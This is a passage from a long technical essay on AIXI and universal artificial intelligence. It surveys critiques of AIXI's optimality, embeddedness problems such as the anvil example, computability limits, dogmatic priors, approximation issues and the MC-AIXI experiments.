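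Wang's definition also has a drawback. He uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt, not the result, so a system that learns sensibly from the past and then does badly in a changed world still counts as adapting. This is reasonable, but it gives theorists no quantity to maximise and designers no way to rank two systems.

### Guarantees that feasible agents can meet

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, starts from AIXI and asks what has to change. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she points out that AIXI does best on average over a huge collection of possible worlds, but may not do well in the one we live in. She wants a guarantee that covers every environment in some class, as Hutter's self-optimising property does. Statisticians call this a frequentist guarantee. Human intelligence gives her some hope that such guarantees exist, because people evolved to gather berries and run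 away from lions but can also write code and design rockets.

She also wants feasible algorithms to meet the guarantee, which makes the problem much harder. Researchers have efficient algorithms with guarantees for environments with few states, but only if the agent can recover from every mistake. With traps, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. This is true even if there are only a few possible environments and none of them has any randomness.

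At the other extreme, Kosoy rules out feasible algorithms for some very large classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit. She expects that some class in between is small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful, and she thinks the existence of such a class is the simplest explanation for the success of deep learning.

Any such class will leave out the real world, which is too complicated to be one of a feasible agent's hypotheses. AIXI has a similar problem, since it considers only computable environments and a world containing another AIXI isn't computable. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that a coin lands heads at least 60 per cent of the time, with the exact figure left open. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result among the remaining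 possibilities, so a bet that pays 1 for heads is worth 0.6. The aim is to prove that if the partial description is true, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the description guarantees. By Kosoy's own account, most of the work remained undone in 2023.

AIXI Labs replies that requiring algorithms to be efficient in the worst case is too restrictive, since AI relies on learned shortcuts. Neural networks are a good example. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network with only three units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers now train networks with many billions of adjustable numbers, and the hard cases in the proof rarely cause them problems. A theory that accepted only provably efficient algorithms would have excluded deep learning.

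This is a strong reply to anyone who wants guarantees for every possible case. It's weaker against Kosoy, who hopes to find the class of problems on which the shortcuts work. It doesn't apply to Russell and Subramanian, whose standard is an average over the environments a machine is likely to meet. It also doesn't give anyone a positive reason to study AIXI, which doesn't need shortcuts.

Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs gives such a reason in answer to a related criticism. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, had argued that Solomonoff induction is a poor model of limited reasoners because it leaves out their uncertainty about calculations they haven't done, such as whether some enormous number is prime. Wyeth thinks this is probably true, but still considers AIXI valuable as a limit. He points out that nobody knows how future systems will cope with limited computation, and doubts that the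 method will matter much for understanding early superintelligences. This conflicts with Wang's view that the way a system copes with its limits is what makes it intelligent.

### The anvil problem

Kosoy also objects that AIXI looks for short programs that output its own observations. Physicists call a theory simple if its equations for particles or fields are simple. AIXI's approach is like judging a theory of physics by how briefly it describes the colours on one person's retina.

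*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a common comparison of AIXI to somebody playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing that happens in the game can damage the player's brain. A real AI would be an embedded agent, part of the world it reasons about, and its program would run on a computer that other parts of that world could heat, break or rewrite. In the standard example, a robot controlled by an approximation of AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer because it has no hypothesis in which this would stop it from thinking.

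The mistake comes from the maxima in AIXI's formula, which assume that the agent will make the best possible choice in every future cycle. Suppose ten cycles remain and a safe button gives a reward of 0.5 each time. A second button gives 1 but overheats the computer, so that the program makes useless choices from then on and gets no more reward. The formula gives the safe plan a value of 5. It gives the second button a value of $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, because it assumes the agent will go back to the safe button afterwards. The agent therefore presses the second button and gets a total reward of 1.

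Rob Bensinger's 2014 dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* sets out the case, drawing partly on Yudkowsky's arguments. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, suggests repairs, starting with a sensor that reads the memory of the computer running it. Bensinger replies that AIXI could learn to predict the sensor's readings perfectly, but its formula would still assume that no damage could affect its future choices.

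Xia then proposes punishing the robot a little whenever it goes near an anvil or a cliff. Xia argues that Solomonoff induction generalises so well that eight painful lessons should be enough for the robot to recognise a ninth danger. Bensinger replies that the robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, so it wouldn't fear a threat they had missed. It might also notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button, or decide to jump off the cliff to find out whether there was a large reward at the bottom.

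Finally, Xia adds programs that stop, to represent death. Bensinger argues that AIXI would never give them much weight, because a program that fits the history and then stops is longer than one that fits the history and carries on.

That argument leaves out the programs in Hutter's mixture that produce a finite history and then run forever without further output. Because of these programs, the probabilities the agent assigns to what it will observe next can add up to less than one. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed treating the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If rewards are never negative, no outcome is worse than death, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. But they proved that the agent becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives. This supports a weaker version of Bensinger's point, since a robot that has never been near an anvil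 may have little reason to think that one could kill it.

The robot could also learn to protect most of its body without any concept of death. A program that simulates the robot's camera and motors would predict blank images and no reward after the anvil lands. A commenter who discussed the problem with Hutter reports that Hutter expects AIXI to build this kind of model by watching itself through its camera, and doubts that the anvil will matter in practice. But the model might leave out the part of the machine that produces and stores the agent's choices, which is the part the hot button damages.

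Wyeth thinks a small extension of AIXI could cover this part too. The agent would compare what its body did with the action its formula selects. After a few mild cases of overheating, it would learn that heat makes its hand press the wrong button, and it would avoid heat because that lowers its reward. This seems right for damage that the agent survives, but it doesn't help with the first anvil. People have the same problem to some extent. One of Bensinger's commenters, a parent, wrote that only precautions and constant watching had stopped this kind of mistake from killing their children.

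### Soares's two games

In June 2014 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) described a game that AIXItl can't win, however large it is and however long it trains. In a small simulated world, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth \$1 and another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth \$100. Omega inspects eight memory registers in Rob's computer and agrees to trade cargo only if they contain a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo.

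If AIXItl controls Rob, it can write only to its output register, so it can never put the required program where Omega looks. A tiny program written for this one game gets the \$100 every time.

The second game is a little more realistic. If Rob and Omega cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats his computer. Omega measures the temperature and refuses to cooperate if it rises, which leaves both with 1. A sensible agent would stop calculating and accept 2. AIXItl can't suspend its enormous search, so it gets 1.

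Hutter's claim that AIXItl is superior to other agents with the same limits therefore fails when the agents' computers are part of the world. Soares concluded that building AI takes more than approximating AIXI ever more closely.

One commenter answered that AIXItl's failure depends on how it is connected to the robot. It could run behind a layer of software that treats each output as a complete program, runs that program, then restores AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl might then win the first game, but the designer would have to know in advance that the layer was needed. AIXItl still wouldn't win the second game, because it would heat the computer while choosing a program.

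Wyeth sees little point in such games because he thinks such situations almost never occur. He also points out that AIXI itself has no source code to read, because no program can implement it. People would do badly too if a doctor refused to treat them until a brain scan showed a particular pattern. They could only try to think certain kinds of thoughts, and Wyeth suggests that a practical version of AIXI should be able to do the same. The comparison with people is less reassuring for software, because others can read its code or, as in Yudkowsky's prisoner's dilemma, copy it exactly.

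### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

Most of this debate was informal until 2025, when Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Ordinary AIXI treats its own actions as free inputs and does not try to explain them. Their variant, "joint AIXI", puts actions and observations into one sequence and predicts the whole sequence with Solomonoff's mixture. Each action is then evidence about how the world works, and programs that predicted it gain weight. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

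The negative result uses about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct digit never settles at 1, and its probability for the whole series of correct rewards falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps the probability of the whole series above a fixed positive number, because the copying rule is one of its environments and has a fixed weight. Solomonoff's error bound depends on a guarantee of this kind, which joint AIXI lacks.

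The positive result comes from a small correction, which rescales the mixture's probabilities for the next digit so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs never output another digit. For example, if the mixture gives 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.01 to the wrong one, the remaining 0.39 is the probability of no digit at all, and rescaling raises the correct digit's probability to about 0.98. With this correction, joint AIXI's predictions converge to certainty in every computable environment without randomness, whatever the actions are.

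Together, the theorems show that without the correction, joint AIXI in the copying environment learns that the wrong digit is very unlikely compared with the correct one. But it keeps returning to the possibility that there will be no next digit, which Martin, Everitt and Hutter would interpret as the possibility of its own death.

Both results are about prediction when an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequences that mislead it, so its behavior in ordinary environments is still an open question. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness. They also don't prove the critics' claim that an embedded AIXI would drop the anvil.

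### Can a small change repair AIXI?

MIRI researchers, including Soares, had found a more thorough repair in 2015. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses, which are all computable. "Reflective AIXI" avoids this problem by letting the agent and all its candidate environments consult the same imaginary device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. This seems to create a paradox if a program asks whether it will output a 1 and then does the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs a 1 half the time.

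Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, which gives a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI. Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and the method works only if every agent uses the same one, as if a single designer had coordinated them. Reflective AIXI also still has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't resolve the objections of Wang or of Russell and Subramanian.

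*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) defines another variant, Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions and relies on these predictions much more than on searching through possible futures. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 by modelling the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the universe. Their model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter think it assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

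In *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth argues that researchers should state AIXI's supposed flaws rigorously within the theory, and expects that many can be repaired or will never arise in practice. In early 2025 he announced rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. He later called this a drastic overstatement and said many of the criticisms were roughly correct but not formal enough.

His best argument for a small repair is that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies. Simple mechanisms such as pain kept most of them from destroying themselves, and they still eventually discovered neuroscience. This shows that an agent can do well with a false picture of itself. But those mechanisms evolved through a huge number of deaths, and a designer who wants to install them in advance has to foresee the dangers. Bensinger made the same objection to punishing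 the robot.

Wyeth concedes that the original AIXI does not cover an AI that improves itself, since its formula assumes that the agent will always be AIXI. He thinks people should first learn to build a modestly superhuman AI that shares their values, and doubts that self-improvement needs much attention below human level. A commenter replied that this leaves out AI at about human level, which could work as a team of engineers on its own successors.

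## Whether the theorems survive approximation

Nobody can build AIXI, so a theorem about it helps a designer only if something similar holds for an agent that can be built. Some programs get closer to AIXI the longer they run, as defenders of the theory point out, but every such program lacks several of AIXI's best properties. Some of AIXI's claimed advantages are empty even for AIXI itself.

### How close a program can get

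Leike and Hutter (2015) argued in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to research. They concluded that AIXI fails this test, but that agents within any fixed margin of the best expected reward can pass it. Ties between actions are one reason for the difference.

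Suppose the left button always pays 1/2. The right button pays $1/2 + 2^{-k}$ if a program P stops after $k$ steps and outputs 1, $1/2 - 2^{-k}$ if P stops after $k$ steps and outputs 0, and exactly 1/2 if P never stops. An agent that has run P for 20 steps without seeing it stop knows that the payments differ by less than one millionth. If it can accept a loss that small, it can press either button. An exactly optimal agent must find the better button whenever there is one, and no program can do this for every P. While P is still running, the agent can't tell whether the buttons pay the same or P will eventually stop and reveal a difference.

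In this example, the agent knows its environment, and a program can calculate each button's value as precisely as you like. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so a program can only keep revising its estimates of the values. The estimates for two tied actions could overtake each other forever, but the program can still settle on one action if it switches only when the other leads by more than a margin. Once the estimates have settled down, it stops switching.

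The other reason affects only agents with an infinite horizon. Some programs in Hutter's mixture eventually stop producing observations, and his original definition of value for these agents counted only the rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever without any further reward. The original definition assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count every reward the agent receives. With this change, for any fixed margin, an infinite-horizon AIXI that comes within that margin of optimal is limit computable on every universal machine, and the margin can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older.

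They proved that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine, but they ruled out limit computability only for the infinite-horizon agent with the original definition of value, and only on particular machines. Saying without qualification that AIXI isn't limit computable therefore goes a little beyond their theorems. For an agent with a finite lifetime, or with the corrected definition, they neither gave a limit-computable method for finding the exact policy nor proved that none exists. This open question hardly matters to a designer, who would accept a loss of one part in a million.

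A much bigger problem is that nobody knows when to stop the program. Sterkenburg explains that anyone using Solomonoff's predictor has to decide at each step when to stop improving the estimate and make a prediction. If a program can make this decision, then the procedure is computable, and by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence. Otherwise, nobody can carry out the method.

Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable contains a similar trap for agents. For any computable agent, there is an environment that gives no reward as long as the actions match the agent's program, but gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first departure from it. This environment is computable, since it only has to run the agent's program and compare actions. The agent always follows its program, so it never earns any reward. AIXI would eventually escape from the same environment. As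 it kept receiving no reward, its expected reward for continuing would fall towards zero, while the hypothesis that a change would bring reward would keep at least its original weight. So every computable approximation of AIXI fails in some environment where AIXI would eventually succeed.

Computable agents can still come as close as you like to AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter measure, but the proof in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* is no practical help in building them. It uses an agent that looks up AIXI's actions for the first few cycles in a table. The proof shows that a correct table exists but doesn't give a way to fill it in. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first ten cycles carry all but about a thousandth of the total weight. With four possible combinations of observation and reward per cycle, a table for those ten cycles needs only 349,525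 entries.

### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

*Bad Universal Priors* also shows that AIXI's behavior can depend almost entirely on the choice of universal machine. Its main example is the "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent stick to a fixed policy because it expects to get zero reward forever if it deviates.

Suppose the policy is "always press left", and the left button has been giving a reward of 1/2. We add one environment, called Dogma, to an ordinary Solomonoff mixture. As long as the agent presses left, Dogma behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts. If the agent ever does anything else, Dogma gives no reward from then on. If Dogma has weight 1/2 and the whole ordinary mixture has weight 1/20, their shares of the total are 10/11 and 1/11.

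On a scale where the best possible future has a value of 1, always pressing left has a value of 1/2. Pressing right has a value of 0 if Dogma is true and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent presses left.

The agent also never changes its mind. Dogma and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions as long as it presses left, so a million presses leave their shares at 10/11 and 1/11. The agent would try something else only if it expected the left button to become almost worthless. If the real environment is Jackpot, where the right button pays 1, the agent earns half of what it could throughout its life.

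This prior comes from a universal machine that differs only slightly from the ordinary one. Programs for the ordinary machine need about four extra bits to run on it. Those four bits add about 1.4 to the upper bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor over an infinite sequence, but the same change can make AIXI lose half the reward in every cycle.

The construction works for any computable policy that keeps earning a reasonable reward. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third one right, AIXI copies it and does worse than coin flipping. An agent that looks only one reward ahead avoids this problem because the prospect of a future without reward doesn't affect its choices. Hutter's result for ergodic Markov decision processes also still holds if the agent looks further and further ahead over time. But other agents that average over a class of environments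 have the same weakness if the class includes environments like Dogma and the designer can choose the weights freely.

A second construction, the "indifference prior", makes every action equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Each program on its machine starts with random bits, one for each cycle of the agent's life, which scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. With two actions, each bit determines whether they are swapped. The agent can't know the bits, so it expects the same results whatever it does. This machine is unnatural, since every program must have more bits than the agent's lifetime has cycles, and changing the lifetime requires a different machine.

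Ruling out unnatural machines in general is much harder. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* calls formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem on its list, and probably the hardest. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the long-run average his method needed doesn't exist. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This leaves open which reference machine to use. It also wouldn't exclude the dogmatic machine in the example, because "always press left" takes very few bits to describe.

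Adding exploration to AIXI helps. BayesExp, the combination of a reward-seeking and a knowledge-seeking agent described earlier, eventually overcomes a dogmatic prior on any machine. But to do so it has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so a designer who wanted a safe agent might prefer one that keeps its dogmatic prior.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

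Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, so it still holds under the dogmatic prior. But every other policy is also Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones.

In the three button environments, Pareto optimality ruled out the stubborn agent, which always presses right, because the curious agent, which tries right once and then keeps the better button, did at least as well everywhere. We can add a fourth environment in which the first press of the right button pays nothing, as in Dud. If the agent then presses right again, it gets 1 in every remaining cycle, but if it presses left, it never gets anything. Over ten cycles, the stubborn agent earns 9 and the curious agent earns 0, so comparison with the curious agent no longer rules out the stubborn one.

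The general proof does this for any policy and any rival that seems to beat it. Since the two policies differ, there is some history after which they choose different actions. The proof constructs an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is always computable, even if the policy isn't, because it stores only one finite history and one action. The class of all computable environments therefore contains, for every policy and every rival, an environment in which the policy gets more reward than the rival.

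The results leave Hutter's claims, and some related standards, in this state:

| Standard, over all computable environments | Result |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Every policy meets it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality, or the highest Legg-Hutter score | AIXI meets it, but only for its own universal machine |
| Self-optimisation | No policy meets it |
| Expected reward converges to the best possible from the agent's current position | No policy meets it |
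| The same, but only on average over time | BayesExp meets it and AIXI doesn't |

*Bad Universal Priors* concludes that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows, but the dogmatic agent does this perfectly too. These theorems therefore fail as a guide to design even without approximation. A designer can still use the results for narrower classes, such as bandit problems, but has to choose the class and the weights.

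### Convergence or approximation

Solomonoff's predictor seems to be in a better position than AIXI, because predictors based on different universal machines eventually agree (with probability 1, on data from any computable source). Its defenders usually cite this agreement when critics object that the predictor depends on the choice of machine. They answer the objection that it is uncomputable by saying that programs can approximate it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they can't rely on both answers.

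Two predictors are sure to converge if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Solomonoff's predictors meet this condition because each universal machine can simulate every other. Computable predictors may not, because by Putnam's argument each one gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence can differ from one predictor to another.

A simple predictor treats each bit as the flip of a fair coin. It gives probability zero to the infinite sequence of all zeros, since the probability of $n$ zeros in a row is $2^{-n}$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. A second predictor gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. If the first ten bits are zeros, the second predictor gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 to the claim that all later bits will be zeros too, while the first still gives it zero. If the zeros continue,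 the second predictor's probability for this claim approaches 1 and the first's stays at 0, so their disagreement approaches the maximum possible. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which shows that this danger is general. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that another gives zero, the first must also give some positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives them to complete disagreement.

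The coin predictor isn't a serious approximation to Solomonoff induction, and Neth shows only that sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, not that they will disagree. We could guarantee agreement by accepting only approximations that rule out the same things. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid.

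A referee suggested that someone could instead adopt Solomonoff's exact probabilities as their own and use the approximations only as tools for calculating them, like a pocket calculator that rounds its answers. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold probabilities that no program could produce. It is unclear what would make it true that the agent had those probabilities rather than the ones it acts on.

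The dilemma is very damaging to the claim that Solomonoff induction gives an objective starting point for science. It is less damaging to an engineer, whose system will make assumptions about the world anyway, but the engineer can't justify those assumptions on the grounds that they approximate Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits on computation. The machine can be chosen so that the only program that fits within the limits is the predictor you already have. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal therefore amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that designers would do better to think hard about which assumptions suit their problem.

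The convergence answer doesn't work even for ideal AIXI. The dogmatic hypothesis keeps the same share of the weight as long as the agent presses left, so AIXI can behave differently forever on the dogmatic machine than on an ordinary one.

### An easy rule that AIXItl may never learn

The hash-function game from the earlier debate shows how a limit on computation can prevent learning. Button 1 always pays a dollar and button 0 never does. Each round starts with a long string, and the player sees the short string that produces it only after pressing a button. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* argues that even after a million rounds, AIXItl might not learn which button pays.

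Suppose AIXItl has played 999 rounds. It has received both strings from each round and can check that the short one produces the long one. In round 1,000, it has received only the long string. It can't prove that a matching short string exists, so its candidate programs can't use the simple hypothesis that this round is like the others.

They can fall back on a hypothesis that treats the new string as random. Such a hypothesis must include a change in round 1,000, and specifying that number takes about ten bits. But once a program has singled out this round, it can easily change other things in it too. One program might make the string random and leave the reward on button 1, while another makes the string random and moves the reward to button 0. If the second happens to be three bits shorter on the chosen universal machine, it has eight times the weight, and AIXItl presses button 0.

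The agent gets nothing and then sees the short string, which shows that round 1,000 followed the old rule. In round 1,001, it faces the same two hypotheses with 1,001 in place of 1,000. It has no evidence against either, because both are about a round that hasn't finished. It can therefore make the same mistake every time, no matter how many rounds it has played.

A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the reward, so AIXItl should be able to ignore them as it would random noise. Someone replied that if you could tell that the new string was *not* a valid hash, you would have good reason to think the game had changed. AIXItl treats its failure to prove the string valid as if it were this kind of evidence. With real noise, every round would look equally random, so the agent would have no reason to treat the latest one differently.

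The argument is informal, and its author admits having no proof that even AIXI would usually press the right button. It also depends on a universal machine that happens to favor the swap. Still, it exposes a real gap in the theory, because AIXItl has no way to be fairly confident about a calculation it hasn't done, whereas a person assumes without checking that the new string is probably like the earlier ones. Dropping AIXItl's proofs wouldn't obviously solve this, because a program that adds up Solomonoff's weights for a fixed time also leaves out every hypothesis it hasn't had time to test.

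### Closer to the ideal, worse results

These examples show that an agent doesn't always improve as it becomes more like AIXI. Economists have known of a similar problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. They showed that when one of the conditions for an ideal economy can't be met, meeting all the others is generally not the best policy, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

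A polluting monopoly is a standard example. In an ideal economy, firms compete and also pay for the damage they do. If the government can't make firms pay for pollution, breaking up the monopoly can make things worse, because the monopoly's high price limits how much it sells and therefore how much it pollutes. Suppose buyers value the first ton of some chemical at 9.5, the second at 8.5, and so on down, and each ton costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to a river. The monopoly would sell 4 tons, which are worth 32 to the buyers, cost 8 to make and do 16 of damage, for a net gain of 8. Competing firms would sell 8 tons, which are worth 48, cost 16 to make and do 32 of damage, for a net gain of zero.

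The same thing can happen to an approximation of AIXI, which falls short in both its model of the world and its planning. Go back to Dud, Jackpot and Trap with their original program lengths of 2, 3 and 4 bits, and suppose three cycles remain. A limited agent considers only programs of up to 3 bits, so it has never heard of Trap. It also looks only one reward ahead. We can then improve its planning without improving its model:

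| Agent | Longest program considered | Cycles planned | First press | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited in both ways | 3 bits | 1 | Left | 1.5 |
| Better planning, same model | 3 bits | 3 | Right | 1.43 |
| AIXI | No limit | 3 | Left | 1.5 |

The last column uses AIXI's own weights for all three environments. The agent that is limited in both ways happens to do as well as AIXI, because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to try the right button and so avoids a danger that its model omits. With better planning, the agent calculates that it's worth giving up half a unit to find out whether the right button gives a reward, so it presses the button even when the true environment is Trap.

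Computer scientists have seen this in games as well. Around 1980 Dana Nau found a family of simple board games in which looking further ahead led programs to choose worse moves, because errors in judging the final positions built up faster than the extra search could correct them. Chess programs, however, generally play better when they search deeper.

The theory of the second best doesn't show that approximating AIXI is a mistake. If the model and the planning both improve without limit, the agent's score approaches AIXI's. But a designer always stops short of that limit, and the limit results don't guarantee that each improvement before it will raise the score. Whether the next one will help depends on the agent's other weaknesses, so the designer has to test the agent or analyse that particular design to find out.

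### Repairs since 2025

Recent work has repaired some of the mathematics, mostly by dealing with programs that stop producing observations. For example, in 2025 Wyeth and Hutter applied a rescaling to joint AIXI, the variant that also predicts its own actions, but this restores only a guarantee about prediction.

A second repair extends AIXI to goals other than reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let the designer assign a utility, or score, to each complete history. They hope that letting users specify goals directly might help with AI alignment. But a complete history may be infinite, and some of the agent's hypotheses describe only the beginning of one. The agent therefore needs a way to score futures that its hypothesis doesn't finish.

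One answer is to treat the missing probability as a chance of death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter had proposed. Suppose an environment offers a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 but a 50 per cent chance of death before the reward arrives. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. For more general goals, the designer must also decide how good or bad it is for each possible history to end early.

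Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. In that case, the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, but the world may go on. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to an outcome with a utility of 1, and 0.1 to an outcome with a utility of 0.2, so that 0.3 is missing. If the missing part means death, with a utility of zero, the total is 0.62. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst of the outcomes that could still happen, which adds $0.3 \times 0.2$ for a total of 0.68. This second calculation is called a Choquet integral.

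For ordinary rewards that are never negative, the Choquet integral gives the same value as Leike and Hutter's corrected definition, so the new theory includes the usual AIXI as a special case. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, which is roughly one that events in the very distant future barely affect. Their computability results are slightly better for the ignorance reading than for ordinary expected utility. With this repair, a much wider range of goals therefore has a well-defined best policy and some way to approach it.

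Sterkenburg is sceptical of attempts to find a meaning in the missing probability. He considers it mainly a technical device that lets a mixture of hypotheses include itself and still be approximable from below. If we thought the data might end, he asks, why wouldn't we represent that possibility in the data?

Whichever reading is right, neither repair gives a designer a stopping time or a reason to prefer one universal machine over another, and neither removes the dogmatic prior. That prior never stops making predictions, because after the first forbidden press it predicts zero reward in every later cycle.

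## Whether AIXI has led to working programs

A programmer can copy the structure of AIXI's formula without settling any of these mathematical questions. The best-known attempt is MC-AIXI, a program that Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built by replacing each half of the formula with an algorithm that runs on an ordinary workstation. They described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), and the final version appeared in a journal in 2011. They wrote that nobody had known whether the theory could inspire practical algorithms, and that their program showed it could.

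### What replaced the two halves of the formula

AIXI learns through its sum over programs, whereas MC-AIXI uses context-tree weighting, a data compression method from 1995 that predicts each bit from the bits just before it. Each model in this method is a tree of questions about recent bits, with a count of 0s and 1s at the end of every branch. One simple model might use no earlier bits and give the next bit about a 70 per cent chance of being a 1. Another might use the last bit and, if that was a 0, also the one before.

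Trees with fewer questions get more weight, much as short programs do in Solomonoff's mixture. There are five trees that use at most the last two bits. The tree with no questions has a weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. With five bits, there are 458,330 trees. With 32 bits, the shortest memory in the experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. Context-tree weighting can still calculate their exact weighted average, because the trees share branches and each new bit changes only about 32 of the counts.

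AIXI plans by computing its alternating maxima and sums. In the group's version of Pac-Man, the player has four moves and can receive 65,536 different observations, so a full search just four moves deep would cover about $5 \times 10^{21}$ futures. MC-AIXI instead samples a few hundred. In each sample, it chooses a move, draws an observation at random from the trees' predictions, and repeats these steps until it reaches the horizon. It favors moves that have done well in earlier samples, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. This is a version of UCT, a search method from 2006 that Go programmers were already using. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge to the values a full search would give.

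### The guarantee that survives

Solomonoff's error bound also applies to the trees, in a more useful form. If one of the trees describes the environment correctly and has a weight of $2^{-20}$, the total expected squared error is at most about 14, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of cycles. The average error per cycle therefore shrinks towards zero, as does the average error in the agent's estimate of how much reward any fixed policy will earn.

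This holds if the environment's rules never change and depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, Hutter's self-optimising theorem should apply, and the agent's average reward should approach the best possible as its lifetime grows. Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for this isn't completely rigorous. The theorem covers only countable mixtures, and theirs is uncountable because the probabilities in the trees can take any value.

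MC-AIXI, as run in their experiments, doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem is about an agent that plans to the end of its life, but MC-AIXI planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Planning so few cycles ahead often reveals no benefit in exploring, so the group made the program choose some actions at random. In Pac-Man, nearly all its actions were random at first, and about 37 per cent still were after 100,000 cycles.

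### The test games

The group tested MC-AIXI on eight small problems and on Pac-Man. The table shows how much experience it needed to play almost perfectly, how long it then searched before each move, and its average reward. For the last column, the group replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first move and then plays at random.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Seconds per move | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
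|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

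MC-AIXI's planning helped it in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. An agent that plays at random until the opponent wins with rock, then plays paper, earns an average of 0.1 per round. It can do better by always playing scissors in the random rounds. Its average in those rounds is still zero, but the opponent wins with rock three times as often, and the agent is certain to win the round after each of those losses. This raises the overall average to 0.25, the best possible, and MC-AIXI achieved it.

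In extended tiger, the agent must find out which of two doors hides a tiger. It can hear the tiger only while sitting down and can open a door only after standing up. The simpler planner lost reward on average in this game, but in most of the others it did about as well as the tree search. The group concluded that in such modest tests, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning.

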